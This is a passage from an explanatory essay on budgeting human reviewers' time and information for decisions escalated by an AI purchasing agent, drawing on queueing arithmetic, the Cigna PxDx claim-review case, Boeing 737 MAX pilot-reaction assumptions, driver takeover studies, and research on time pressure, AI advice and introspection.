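Adding 18 seconds to each case increases the work by a fifth but more than triples the wait, because a manager can clear a backlog only in the time that new requests don't fill. Suppose a burst of requests leaves her ten minutes behind. At 75% load, an average of 45 seconds of new work arrives each minute, so she gains 15 seconds a minute and catches up in 40 minutes. At 95% load, she gains 3 seconds a minute and needs 200 minutes, which is longer than her session.

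These are long-run averages, and a two-hour session would end before a queue at 95% load reached its average length. Leftover cases would wait until the next day, and by then some of the quotes would have expired.

If the four managers share a queue, so that any of them can take the next case, the average wait at 75% load falls from 4.5 minutes to about 46 seconds, according to the version of the formula for several servers. This requires giving each manager authority over the others' budgets, which many companies wouldn't want.

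The spare quarter also covers absences. When one of the four managers is on holiday, 240 cases at 90 seconds each take exactly the six hours that the other three have between them.

The formula matters less for a manager who opens her approvals twice a day, because most of the wait is the time until she next looks. It is better suited to a support desk or a control room, where someone is always on duty.

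Plants set a limit on the alarm rate as well as on the time. Digital Refining's *Demystifying alarm management standards* says that both ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, a widely used British guide, identify a "maximum manageable" alarm rate. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation* gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, which ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The four managers would get five cases every ten minutes on an ordinary day. That is a lot of judgments to make in a row, although approving a purchase differs from answering an alarm.

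Digital Refining also warns about safety calculations that count an operator's response as a layer of protection. Some plants assume an unrealistically low chance that the operator will fail to respond, especially where alarm rates have exceeded the manageable maximum. A company that lists "manager reviews the purchase" among its financial controls could likewise overestimate its protection if the manager has sixty cases to review before lunch.

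### When the budget is too small

At a planned load of 75%, the four managers have 360 minutes a day, enough for 45 cases at 8 minutes each, but the agent sends 240. The company has four ways to close the gap, and it will probably need more than one.

The agent can send fewer cases. Some reductions have no downside, such as combining twenty requests for the same new vendor into one question about the vendor. But to get from 240 cases to 45, the agent would have to decide many more purchases itself, which is reasonable only where reliable data is enough to decide them and mistakes do little harm.

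Adding people would also work, but at 8 minutes a case the company would need 22 managers with two hours each, and it may not have that many people with the authority to approve. A purchasing officer who checks the vendors first could take on part of the work at a lower cost.

A narrower question reduces the work in each case. If the manager only has to judge the vendor, she can skip the price and the policy. The risk is that no person checks the price, so the agent's own check has to be good enough to rely on without human review.

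A better handoff packet can save a manager from looking things up, but the time saved only counts if a test shows that she still decides as accurately as before. One manager needed four minutes each on old requests to get 95 in 100 right. If that held for all 240 cases, the company would still need eleven managers.

If the company both halved the escalations to 120 and cut the time per decision to three minutes, the work would take exactly the 360 minutes that its four managers have.

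If the company does nothing about the gap, the managers will have to skim cases or leave some unanswered. Either could look like success on a dashboard. The tianpan.co post points out that when a customer gives up waiting in a queue, the case is never counted as handled by a person, so a neglected queue raises the agent's apparent completion rate.

### What happens when nobody answers

Under any plan, some cases will time out before the person decides, and the default action will apply. If 10% of 240 cases a day time out, the default determines the outcome of 24 purchases a day. The default is therefore a spending policy, so someone with authority over spending should choose it.

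Many teams never do. The tianpan.co post notes that modern agent frameworks can pause a run, save its state and wait indefinitely for a person. For the chairs, waiting indefinitely means the quote lapses, even if no one intended it.

In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a *whisper* is a timed question with a default action. An agent sends one mid-task, for instance to ask whether to refund or replace an item, or whether to read a policy clause conservatively. The protocol separates whispers from reviews, because there is no finished work to review yet, and from chat, where an answer can take any form and may never come.

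CHAP also requires software to distinguish a person who declines to decide from one who hasn't responded. If a manager often replies "I shouldn't decide this", the cases are going to the wrong person, but if she often doesn't reply at all, she probably has too many. A log that shows only "not approved" hides this difference, and one that records a timed-out order as "approved" would mislead an auditor.

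The organisation that uses the protocol chooses the default. The protocol is still a draft, and its designers say it can't protect against someone who approves without reading.

#### Choosing the default

The default for the chairs can be either to let the quote lapse or to place the order. If the manager would have approved, a lapse costs the company $400. If she would have refused, an automatic order costs up to $480, the 15% charge for returning $3,200 of chairs. On these invented figures, ordering is the cheaper default if she approves more than about 55% of such requests.

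It still seems a bad default, and the $400 is a reasonable price for keeping the spending rule. The default would give the agent authority it lacks under the rule, and employees would soon learn to get purchases through by submitting them when their manager is away.

Doing nothing is often the safe default because it leaves things as they were, but it is unsafe when things get worse during the wait. Suppose the company's fire insurance ends at midnight, and the agent escalates the renewal to a director who doesn't answer. Doing nothing would leave every office uninsured. Renewing for a full year would commit the company to a policy that nobody has looked at. A one-month extension, if the insurer offers one, costs little and lets the director decide later. Where such a holding action exists, it is usually the best default.

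The same problem comes up when the agent detects possible use of a stolen company card. Blocking the card for an hour will annoy the employee if the card wasn't stolen, but leaving it open could cost thousands. The company can let the agent block the card by default, as long as someone can unblock it quickly.

Before the default takes effect, the agent should try to get an answer. It could remind the manager halfway through the response window and pass the question to a named deputy with an hour left. The deputy also needs time to read the case, so the company has to include those minutes in the deputy's time budget.

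### Cigna's claim reviews

The American health insurer Cigna shows what can happen when throughput alone determines how much time a person has for each decision. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of doctors' time in total.

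Cigna has a claim-review process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The company lists the diagnoses for which it considers each test or treatment necessary, and software flags claims that don't match. According to former employees, doctors then sign off on the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing off on fifty denials took ten seconds.

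The reviews were fast for economic reasons. An ordinary denial, in which a nurse screens the claim and a doctor reviews it, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to examine them. PxDx made it cheap to refuse them. In 2014, for example, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, and did so after estimating that it would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, saving about $2.4 million. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. If each review had taken five minutes, those 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly seventy doctors working full time for the two months.

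Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. ProPublica doesn't mention a similar score for accuracy, and appeals would have revealed few of the mistakes, since Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna denied his claim for a $350 vitamin D test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified.

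Pressure to work quickly may have extended beyond PxDx. According to a news investigation reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, a Cigna doctor named Day researched guidelines and checked patients' records before denying care. She cleared fewer cases than many of her peers.

#### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) said that press reports had misrepresented PxDx, which it described as simple software that matches codes and is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. According to Cigna, the review happens after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care. Cigna said that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that most of the claims that go through it are paid automatically, and that its denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. It also said that Medicare's administrators and other insurers use similar processes. According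 to ProPublica, Medicare and Medicaid automatically stop wrongly coded claims but don't reject payment on medical grounds this way.

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. In its public reply, Cigna made points that limit the harm PxDx could have done, but it didn't give a different figure for how long its doctors spent on claims.

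#### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). The patients' insurance plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that its process met this condition because doctors used the software. The court held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language. It added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly can't even oversee the software.

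At that stage a court takes the patients' allegations as true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. The court also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits. It dismissed three patients' remaining claims because they had no evidence against Cigna's statement that PxDx hadn't processed their insurance claims. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm.

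The case is still open. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent a class of 3 million people. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed giving Cigna until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

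#### What Cigna could have done instead

The plans promised a medical director's decision, and California law lets only a licensed physician or a competent health professional deny care as medically unnecessary. An insurer under those rules has to use the time a doctor needs per claim to work out how many claims its doctors can deny in a day. For claims beyond that number, it has to add doctors or pay the claims, as Cigna used to. Without those rules, if matching a procedure to a list of diagnoses is enough to settle whether a claim is payable, a doctor's signature adds nothing, and the insurer could automate the denial openly and have its doctors handle appeals.

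More time alone would not have been enough. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims sent to them for denial lacked basic information such as the patient's gender. Even with five minutes for each claim, a doctor would have had to spend the first minute finding the file.

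## How much time the decision takes, and what a limit does to it

A company can calculate a time budget from its workload, but it has to watch people decide to learn how long a good decision takes. Nobody in the interview times managers on closed cases to see whether Oduya's "under two minutes" is enough, so the figure is only a hope. Aircraft makers have made similar assumptions about pilots, and two crashes led investigators to check one of them closely.

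### The seconds assumed for pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two planes. Both planes were 737 MAX 8s with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). MCAS pushes the nose down by moving the stabilizer, a horizontal surface on the tail, when a sensor shows the nose pointing too high. On both flights, one sensor gave a falsely high reading. The pilots could stop each movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would start again five seconds later. To keep MCAS from moving the stabilizer again, they had to turn off the stabilizer's motor with two cutout switches.

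Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an airliner, the manufacturer has to assess how serious each possible failure would be. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize the problem and act immediately. FAA guidance presumed that pilots would recognize a runaway stabilizer and complete the procedure within four seconds, and Boeing assumed the same for MCAS, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The assumption followed accepted certification standards (Aviation Week, *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*). But a review panel that the FAA commissioned after the crashes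 found no studies to support the guidance on reaction times.

Boeing took its own measurements in simulator sessions in 2012. One test pilot, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds, which was too slow, and found the result catastrophic. Boeing repeated both results in internal documents from 2015 to 2018 and described four seconds as typical. The House Transportation Committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about the slower reaction, and the program's chief engineer said he learned of it only while preparing for his interview with the committee. Two pilots are a tiny sample, and the tests covered only one maneuver, a tightening turn, so ten seconds wouldn't be the limit in every situation.

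The simulator tests were also easier than the real failure. Boeing moved the stabilizer and watched how pilots responded, without simulating the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. On the accident flights, that reading also set off a stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which of several procedures to follow.

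The Ethiopian captain began to counter the first nose-down movement about 12 seconds after it started, by the NTSB's timings. The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 activations in six minutes. But neither crew used the cutout switches first, and by the time the Ethiopian crew did use them, the plane was already trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. On the Lion Air plane's previous flight, a different crew had the same fault, used the switches after several activations and landed safely. A single reaction time can't describe all three crews, because they reacted to the movement much sooner than they identified its cause.

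The NTSB asked the FAA to have Boeing and other airliner makers recheck every assessment that assumed pilots would act immediately and correctly, this time including all the alerts that could sound together. It also asked for validated methods of testing such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action. HeraldNet reported a suggestion that tests include regular airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots.

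Purchase approvals are far less dangerous, but a team timing them can make the same mistakes. It might test a few enthusiastic managers in a quiet room, on cases with one problem each. In daily use, one out-of-date vendor record could raise five flags at once, and the manager would have to work out that they share a cause.

Even a high success rate can be too low when a fleet makes a great many flights. *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (Polek, 2019) reports that US authorities concluded that 99 of 100 crews could react successfully within ten seconds. The projection in the title shows how much the remaining one in a hundred matters.

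### What an average hides: drivers taking over from automation

Car researchers have measured handoffs more often than aircraft makers have. When an automated driving system reaches a situation it can't handle, it signals the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average take-over time across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, measured from the signal, or from the event itself, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

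Average takeover times for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment, people who had to brake at a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds, while people who saw a 60-second countdown took nearly 20. Drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer than those who weren't, and drivers taking over for the second time were a second faster than on their first.

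People also took 1.35 seconds longer on average when they had more time available. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers who aren't in a hurry check their mirrors and adjust their seating position first. The length of a take-over therefore depends partly on how much time people have, and the same is probably true of purchase reviews. The eight minutes that Oduya's managers originally spent on each review may be more than a review needs.

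A car that allowed every driver 2.72 seconds would fail many of them. Zhang and colleagues found that the spread of take-over times grows with the average (a correlation of 0.82), so the conditions that slow people down also make them less predictable. As an invented illustration, suppose drivers in one situation average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, and their times have the long right tail that is typical of reaction times (a lognormal distribution). Then:

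- 3 seconds is too short for about 41% of drivers
- 5.8 seconds is enough for 95%
- about 8 seconds is enough for 99%

Zhang and colleagues say that unusually slow drivers determine the risk of collision, and that the averages in their paper can't show how much time is safe. Those averages also leave out people who never reacted, and nearly all the studies used simulators, where reacting slowly has no real consequences.

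Several of the studies found that drivers with little time responded quickly but dangerously, by braking or steering too hard. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a low average take-over time shouldn't necessarily be a design goal, and that engineers should make sure drivers have enough time, for example by using longer-range sensors.

### How a time limit changes the use of AI advice

Drivers and pilots mostly have to act quickly, while the manager has to judge whether a recommendation is right. A few experiments have put people under time pressure while an AI system advised them.

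#### Hotel reviews with a 30-second timer

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 online workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 24 reviews of 45 to 120 words. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer, and then confirmed or changed their own. For a third of the reviews, they earned 50 cents per correct answer. For another third, they also lost 80 cents per wrong answer. For the rest, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds, with a timer on the screen.

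The AI was designed to be wrong about half of the reviews, so the experiment tested whether people could tell good advice from bad. Under the timer, overall accuracy fell slightly, but the way people used the advice changed more. When timed, people who also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT corrected significantly fewer of their wrong first answers after good advice and kept significantly fewer of their right first answers after bad advice. In the statistical model across all the conditions, though, time pressure was clearly linked only to the second problem, over-reliance.

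People took about 30 seconds per review on average without a timer, and about 20 seconds with a 30-second timer. Some of that drop is to be expected, since the timer discouraged the slowest judgments. But Haduong and Smith attribute the worse use of advice to rushing, which suggests that a countdown can make people decide faster than the limit requires. A company that puts a countdown on its approval screen should check whether managers start deciding long before it runs out.

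The written explanations raised accuracy overall, even though ChatGPT could have written one for either answer. They helped less under the timer, perhaps because people had less time to read them. This is a problem for a handoff packet, because an explanation adds reading to a decision that already has a time limit.

#### Pathologists estimating tumor cells

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI system's estimates to help them. In each round, half of the images had a time limit.

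The AI's estimates improved performance overall and reduced the harm the time limit did when the experts worked alone, so advice can help even when time is limited. But in about 7% of cases, an expert changed a correct estimate to a wrong one after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. This didn't happen more often under the time limit, but the resulting errors were larger. The experts also relied on the AI more when time was short. Those with more professional experience relied on it less.

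Researchers often measure this reliance as the weight a person gives to advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight on the AI's advice is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate had slightly less influence than the expert's own first estimate, both with and without a time limit. The AI's influence was greater under the time limit.

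They call this anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first information one sees. However, Rosbach and colleagues note that moving halfway toward independent, well-meant advice is generally rational, so equal weights aren't a mistake in themselves. The larger errors under time pressure are better evidence of a problem than the equal weights are.

The earlier paper *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) appears to report the same experiment, with the same task, design and number of experts (28), so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. It examines cases where the AI agreed with an expert's own mistake. Such agreement made experts more likely to follow the AI, but this effect was weaker under time pressure, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

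#### Why the results differ

Other experiments seem to conflict on whether more time makes people follow the AI more or less. Rastogi and colleagues found in 2022 that more time helped people move away from the AI's wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues found in 2023 that people who received advice after making a first decision adopted it more when they had more time.

The timing of the advice could explain this. People who see a recommendation before they have formed a view start from it and need time to find reasons to depart from it, while those who have already decided start from their own answer and need time to take the advice seriously. In both cases, people in a hurry stay close to where they started. The pathologists fit this explanation, since they had the AI's estimate in front of them while they worked and relied on it more when rushed.

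The hotel review results only partly fit this explanation. People under the timer corrected fewer of their mistakes, as it predicts, but they also gave up more of their right answers. This may be because people detect these fake reviews only about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, so participants had little reason to stick with their first answers. Pathologists, by contrast, can draw on years of training to question a doubtful number. Earlier studies of automation also disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely on it more, so the effect probably depends on the task as well.

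In 2024, Swaroop and colleagues compared advice given before and after a first decision, with and without time pressure, on a medical task simplified for people without medical training. Haduong and Smith call that experiment's findings on time pressure limited, and see the slight fall in accuracy in their own study as similar.

None of these experiments involved managers approving purchases, so we can't use them to work out how many minutes to allow for the chairs. They do suggest which errors to expect. If the manager sees the agent's recommendation first and has too little time, she will probably approve bad recommendations. If she has to commit to her own answer before seeing the agent's, she may ignore good recommendations, and she will need time for two decisions instead of one.

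### Reading the decision time off a curve

A company can measure decision time with closed cases. It sorts them by type and has managers decide some under each of several time limits, using new cases each time so that nobody remembers the answers. It then plots the share of correct decisions against the time allowed. The results might look like this for cases shown without the agent's recommendation (all figures invented):

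| Type of case | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat order from a known vendor | 96% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Vendor off the preferred list, like the chairs | 78% | 88% | 95% | 96% |
| New service contract | 60% | 68% | 79% | 88% |

Next, someone responsible for the cost of mistakes sets the accuracy the company requires. At 95%, the decision time is four minutes for a vendor that isn't on the list and under one minute for a repeat order. Decisions on service contracts don't reach 95% accuracy even in eight minutes. More time might help, but the manager may also be missing information or be the wrong person to ask.

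The team has to set the required accuracy before it looks at the curve. If it looks first and then picks a standard that two minutes happens to meet, the two-minute limit again reflects what the team wants rather than how much time the decision needs.

#### What the agent's recommendation does to the curve

The curve is easy to misread once the manager can see a recommendation. Suppose the agent judges 90 of 100 vendors correctly. A manager who accepts every recommendation without reading anything also gets 90% right, and spends no time doing it. To reach 95%, she has to catch five of the agent's ten mistakes without overturning any of its correct answers. Her time can improve the result only on those ten vendors, so an overall percentage, which mostly reflects the other 90, is a poor measure of what her time adds.

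The company should therefore draw two curves, one for cases where the recommendation is right and one for cases where it is wrong. If the second stays near zero until the third minute, reviewers with a two-minute limit will approve almost every wrong recommendation.

#### Allowing for slow people and slow cases

The curve shows an average, and some managers will need longer. Suppose the company tests ten of them, and the times they need to reach 95% on vendors off the list are 2.5, 3, 3, 3.5, 3.5, 4, 4, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5 minutes. The average is four minutes, but a four-minute limit would be too short for three of the ten. A limit of 5.5 minutes would be too short for only one. A vendor with a complicated history will also take longer than is usual for its type.

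The company should still use the average decision time to work out how many managers it needs. But a limit on a single case, such as a timer or the last moment to escalate before a quote expires, should allow for slower decisions, perhaps up to the 90th or 95th percentile of decision time. The percentile should be higher when the consequences are more serious, as in the example of the 99 in 100 flight crews.

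Practice also affects decision time. If drivers can take over a second faster after doing it once, managers will probably speed up during a test too. To learn how a newly appointed manager will do, a company should look at each person's first few cases separately from the rest.

### When the decision takes longer than the budget

The manager with the chairs has 2.5 minutes per case and needs four. Interpolating between the points of the curve gives an accuracy of about 90% on such cases at 2.5 minutes, which doubles her errors from 5 in 100 to 10. At twelve cases a day, she would make roughly 0.6 extra mistakes a day, or three a week. If a mistake costs $300 on average (also invented), the company loses about $180 a day to save 18 minutes of her time. It should give her the 18 minutes or send her fewer cases.

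Some of the extra time that harder cases need may come from easier ones. Suppose a second manager also has thirty minutes for twelve cases, but six are repeat orders and six involve vendors not on the list. If she spends 2.5 minutes on each case, she will make about 16 mistakes in a month of twenty working days. If she instead spends one minute on each repeat order and four on each of the others, she will make about 11 mistakes in the same thirty minutes a day and reach 95% accuracy on both types. A single time limit for every approval would prevent her from dividing her time this way.

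If the company can't give people more time or shorten the decision, it can lower the required accuracy for cases where mistakes cause small losses, as long as someone with authority over the losses agrees to the new figure. Limiting people to the time available doesn't ensure that they can make the decision accurately enough.

The company should also compare the manager's accuracy within the budget with the agent's. At 2.5 minutes she is right about 90% of the time without help, which is no better than the agent, so her review is worth having only if she catches the agent's mistakes. The curve for its wrong recommendations will show whether she does. If she doesn't, and the type of decision suits automation, the company could let the agent decide openly. If the decision needs a person, she needs the four minutes, and when she can't have them, the case should wait or get a safe default action.

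## Finding out what information the decision needs

The manager spends part of her four minutes looking things up. She checks one system for the vendor's delivery record and an old email for the date the office needs the chairs. The agent could fetch these first, but the team can't build that until it knows what information she needs, and she may not be able to tell them.

### What the direct question misses

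Oduya's question, "what would you need to see to decide in two minutes?", is still a good place to start because it takes almost no effort to ask. The manager might say she needs the price, the vendor's name, who is asking, the remaining budget, and whether the vendor is any good. The team learns which words she uses and probably hears of an item it hadn't thought of. But "whether the vendor is any good" is the decision itself, so someone has to ask what information she would use to judge that.

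Her answer will probably leave out things she does without noticing, like spotting that a quote has no delivery date. It will also leave out information she has never had, because she has learned to manage without it. And it may include things she never opens but thinks a careful manager should check. Adding an item takes her almost no effort, so the list tends to be long.

A better follow-up question is about one past decision: "Think of the last vendor you turned down. What did you look at, and what would have made you say yes?"

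### How well people know what they use

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't observe how they reach a judgment, and that when asked for their reasons, they work out a plausible explanation, much as a stranger would. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position had affected their choice when the interviewer suggested it.

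Another study, by Nisbett and Bellows, is closer to approving a request from a file. Participants read a file about a woman applying to be a counselor. The researchers varied five details, including whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant and then reported how much each detail had influenced them. Their reports closely matched the real influence for ratings of her intelligence, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). But the correlation was only 0.14 for how sympathetic she would be, 0.11 for how flexible she would be, and −0.31 for how much they liked her. People who hadn't seen the file and only guessed how such details would affect someone did about as well on every judgment.

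Nisbett and Wilson argue that people's theories about their own reasons happen to be right when they judge intelligence because everyone shares clear ideas about what shows it.

Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein of studies in which people, mostly clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, stated how heavily they weighed each item in their judgments. The researchers then estimated the real weights from the judgments. Every study that allowed a comparison found serious discrepancies between the stated and estimated weights. Almost all also found some agreement, which Nisbett and Wilson attribute to training, since professionals remember the weights they were taught. If they are right, the manager should report accurately on the items that company policy tells her to check, and less accurately on habits she has picked up herself.

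#### The replies

Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't show how often people are wrong in general. A later reanalysis of the job applicant study also found signs that the readers knew something about their own reasons.

In the most thorough reply, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues point out that the older studies assumed everyone weighs up all the attributes and adds them together. Only 40% of their own participants did so. The rest took shortcuts, such as looking at a single attribute, and a researcher who fits the wrong model to those people will underestimate how well they know their own way of choosing.

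In the new experiments, each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two movies, described by nine attributes, and then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for movies. About half the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. Observers who saw all of a person's choices and earned money for accurate guesses judged the weights less accurately than that person did. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and their average guess was 0.44.

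This is good news for interviews, but the task was easier than describing a job. The nine attributes were on the screen, participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, and they reported as soon as they had finished. Farber (2026), a student thesis on food choices, provides contrary evidence. Only 12.9% of its 471 participants ranked first the attribute with the largest estimated weight in their choices, although 27 choices per person is a small number for estimating nine weights.

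People also varied widely in accuracy, and Morris and colleagues found no questionnaire or ability test that reliably predicted it. A manager who feels sure of her reasons isn't necessarily right about them.

Even if she accurately reports what information she uses, it may not be the information she should use. She might truthfully say that she always checks how professional a vendor's website looks, but that may have nothing to do with whether the chairs arrive.

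#### What people leave out

People find it easier to say how much a listed item matters to their decision than to list the items themselves. In a 1931 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, the psychologist Norman Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically then solved the problem within 45 seconds by turning a cord into a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning.

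Something similar happens with experts at work. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, cite a hospital study of several AI tools that had scored well on accuracy. The hospital found the tools disappointing until managers confronted the gap between what its experts could state and the know-how they used in practice. Neither example gives a percentage that a team could apply to purchasing, but both suggest that the missing items will be ones the manager doesn't think of as information.

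### More information can raise confidence alone

There is experimental evidence against adding more items to an incomplete list just to be safe. The psychologist Paul Slovic described the experiment in a 1973 talk to investment researchers, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. Big Al (2020) reproduces the passage in a blog post, *Study of Horse Handicappers*.

Eight expert handicappers, who predict the results of horse races, looked through 88 items from the horses' past-performance charts. Each chose the five items he would most want, then the 10, 20 and 40. They ranked the horses with each amount of information. On average, they were as accurate with five items as with 40. With more items, three got worse, two improved, and three stayed about the same. But all eight became more confident, and their rankings became less consistent between the first and second time they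 judged a race.

The study was still under way when Slovic described it, and eight people are too few to settle much. Each man had also ranked the extra items lower, so it isn't surprising that they added less. The result also doesn't show that five is the right number of items for a purchase.

The handicappers chose their own five items and performed as well with those as with 40. So asking experts what they need can work if they have to pick a limited number of items. Their confidence didn't indicate which items helped, so "I'd feel better if I could see the contract" is a weak reason to put the contract in a packet.

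### Interviewing about one real case

Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor published the *critical decision method* in 1989. It is an interview about a single incident in which the person's experience made a difference. For the manager, it might go like this:

1. **Choose the incident.** "Tell me about a vendor you nearly approved and were glad you didn't." A routine approval isn't much use, because she will describe the policy.
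2. **Build the timeline.** The interviewer repeats the story back, she corrects it, and together they mark each point where she decided something or changed her mind. Emails and order records help to check the sequence.
3. **Probe each decision point.** "What did you know at that moment? What made you look at the delivery dates? What else did you consider doing? Did it remind you of an earlier order?"
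4. **Ask "what if".** "Suppose they had been late once and not four times. Would you have approved? What would someone new to the job have missed?"

The last two steps identify most of the information the decision needs. If four late deliveries mattered but one wouldn't have, the agent has to send the number, because a note that "there have been delays" isn't enough.

The method still relies on memory. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped as time passes, because people forget the details that influenced them and fill the gaps with general theories. The incident should therefore be recent, and its records should be at hand during the interview. The manager also knows the outcome, and may remember a warning sign as clearer than it was. Because the interviewer asks for unusual incidents, the answers over-represent rare problems, so the team has to find out from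 other sources how often those problems occur.

### Working down from the goal

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how pilots and operators keep track of a situation, developed *goal-directed task analysis*. In this method, an interviewer starts with the person's goal, breaks it into smaller goals, lists the decisions each one requires, and asks what the person would ideally know to make each decision, rather than what they look at now.

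Endsley divides that information into three levels: perceiving the facts, understanding what they mean for the goal, and projecting what will happen next. For the chairs (details invented):

| Step | Question to the manager | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What are you trying to achieve? | Equip the office without wasting money |
| Decision | What do you have to decide? | Whether this vendor is good enough although it left the preferred list |
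| Level 1: facts | What do you need to know? | Two of its last nine orders came late |
| Level 2: meaning | What does that tell you? | It is late more often than the preferred suppliers |
| Level 3: projection | What do you need to predict? | Whether the chairs will arrive before the new staff start on the 14th |

A team that asks the manager only which database fields she wants can easily miss the third level. No field records whether the chairs will arrive in time, so the team will send her the late orders and leave the prediction to her.

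Starting from the goal can also reveal a need that no current system meets. If no one records when the office needs its furniture, observing the manager at work won't reveal that the date would help. However, an ideal list is long, and the analysis doesn't rank the items or show the order in which people use them.

The team should repeat the analysis for each decision, even within the same case, because different decisions can depend on different information. *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* found that family doctors in Ireland gave more weight to mobility and current pain when they rated the severity of back pain cases, and more weight to the patient's motivation when they rated the risk of future disability. Similarly, a packet that helps the manager judge a vendor may be the wrong one for judging whether the office needs chairs.

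### Watching reviews and reading the logs

Interviews give only an outside view of the work. AI Engineer's *Forward-deployed engineering*, a guide for engineers who build software alongside their customers, quotes Vinoo Ganesh, who recalls sending Palantir's engineers out to customers: "You cannot infer from a discovery call how a specific company closes its books." The guide recommends sitting with people while they work and asking about each pause, lookup or call to a colleague as it happens.

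It also recommends separating, in the notes, the procedure people state, the action the observer saw, and the observer's interpretation. Suppose the manager says that she approves from the request form, but opens the vendor's file before she clicks. The observer saw her open the file but doesn't know why. The manager may distrust the form, need a detail that it lacks, or believe that the auditors require the check. The packet should differ in each case, so the observer has to ask her what she was checking and what would have changed her answer.

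Logs record the same behavior over many more cases. The company might find that in 200 reviews of vendors off the preferred list, managers opened the delivery record 130 times, the vendor's emails 90 times and the full contract four times (figures invented), although they had probably all asked for the contract.

Logs have gaps, though. A manager may open a file without reading it, and a phone call to the warehouse leaves no trace in the purchasing system. Managers also can't open information that the system doesn't offer, so the logs won't show that they needed it. If managers suspect that the company is measuring how thorough they are, they may start opening files for show, so the company should tell them what it is collecting and why.

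### The request trial

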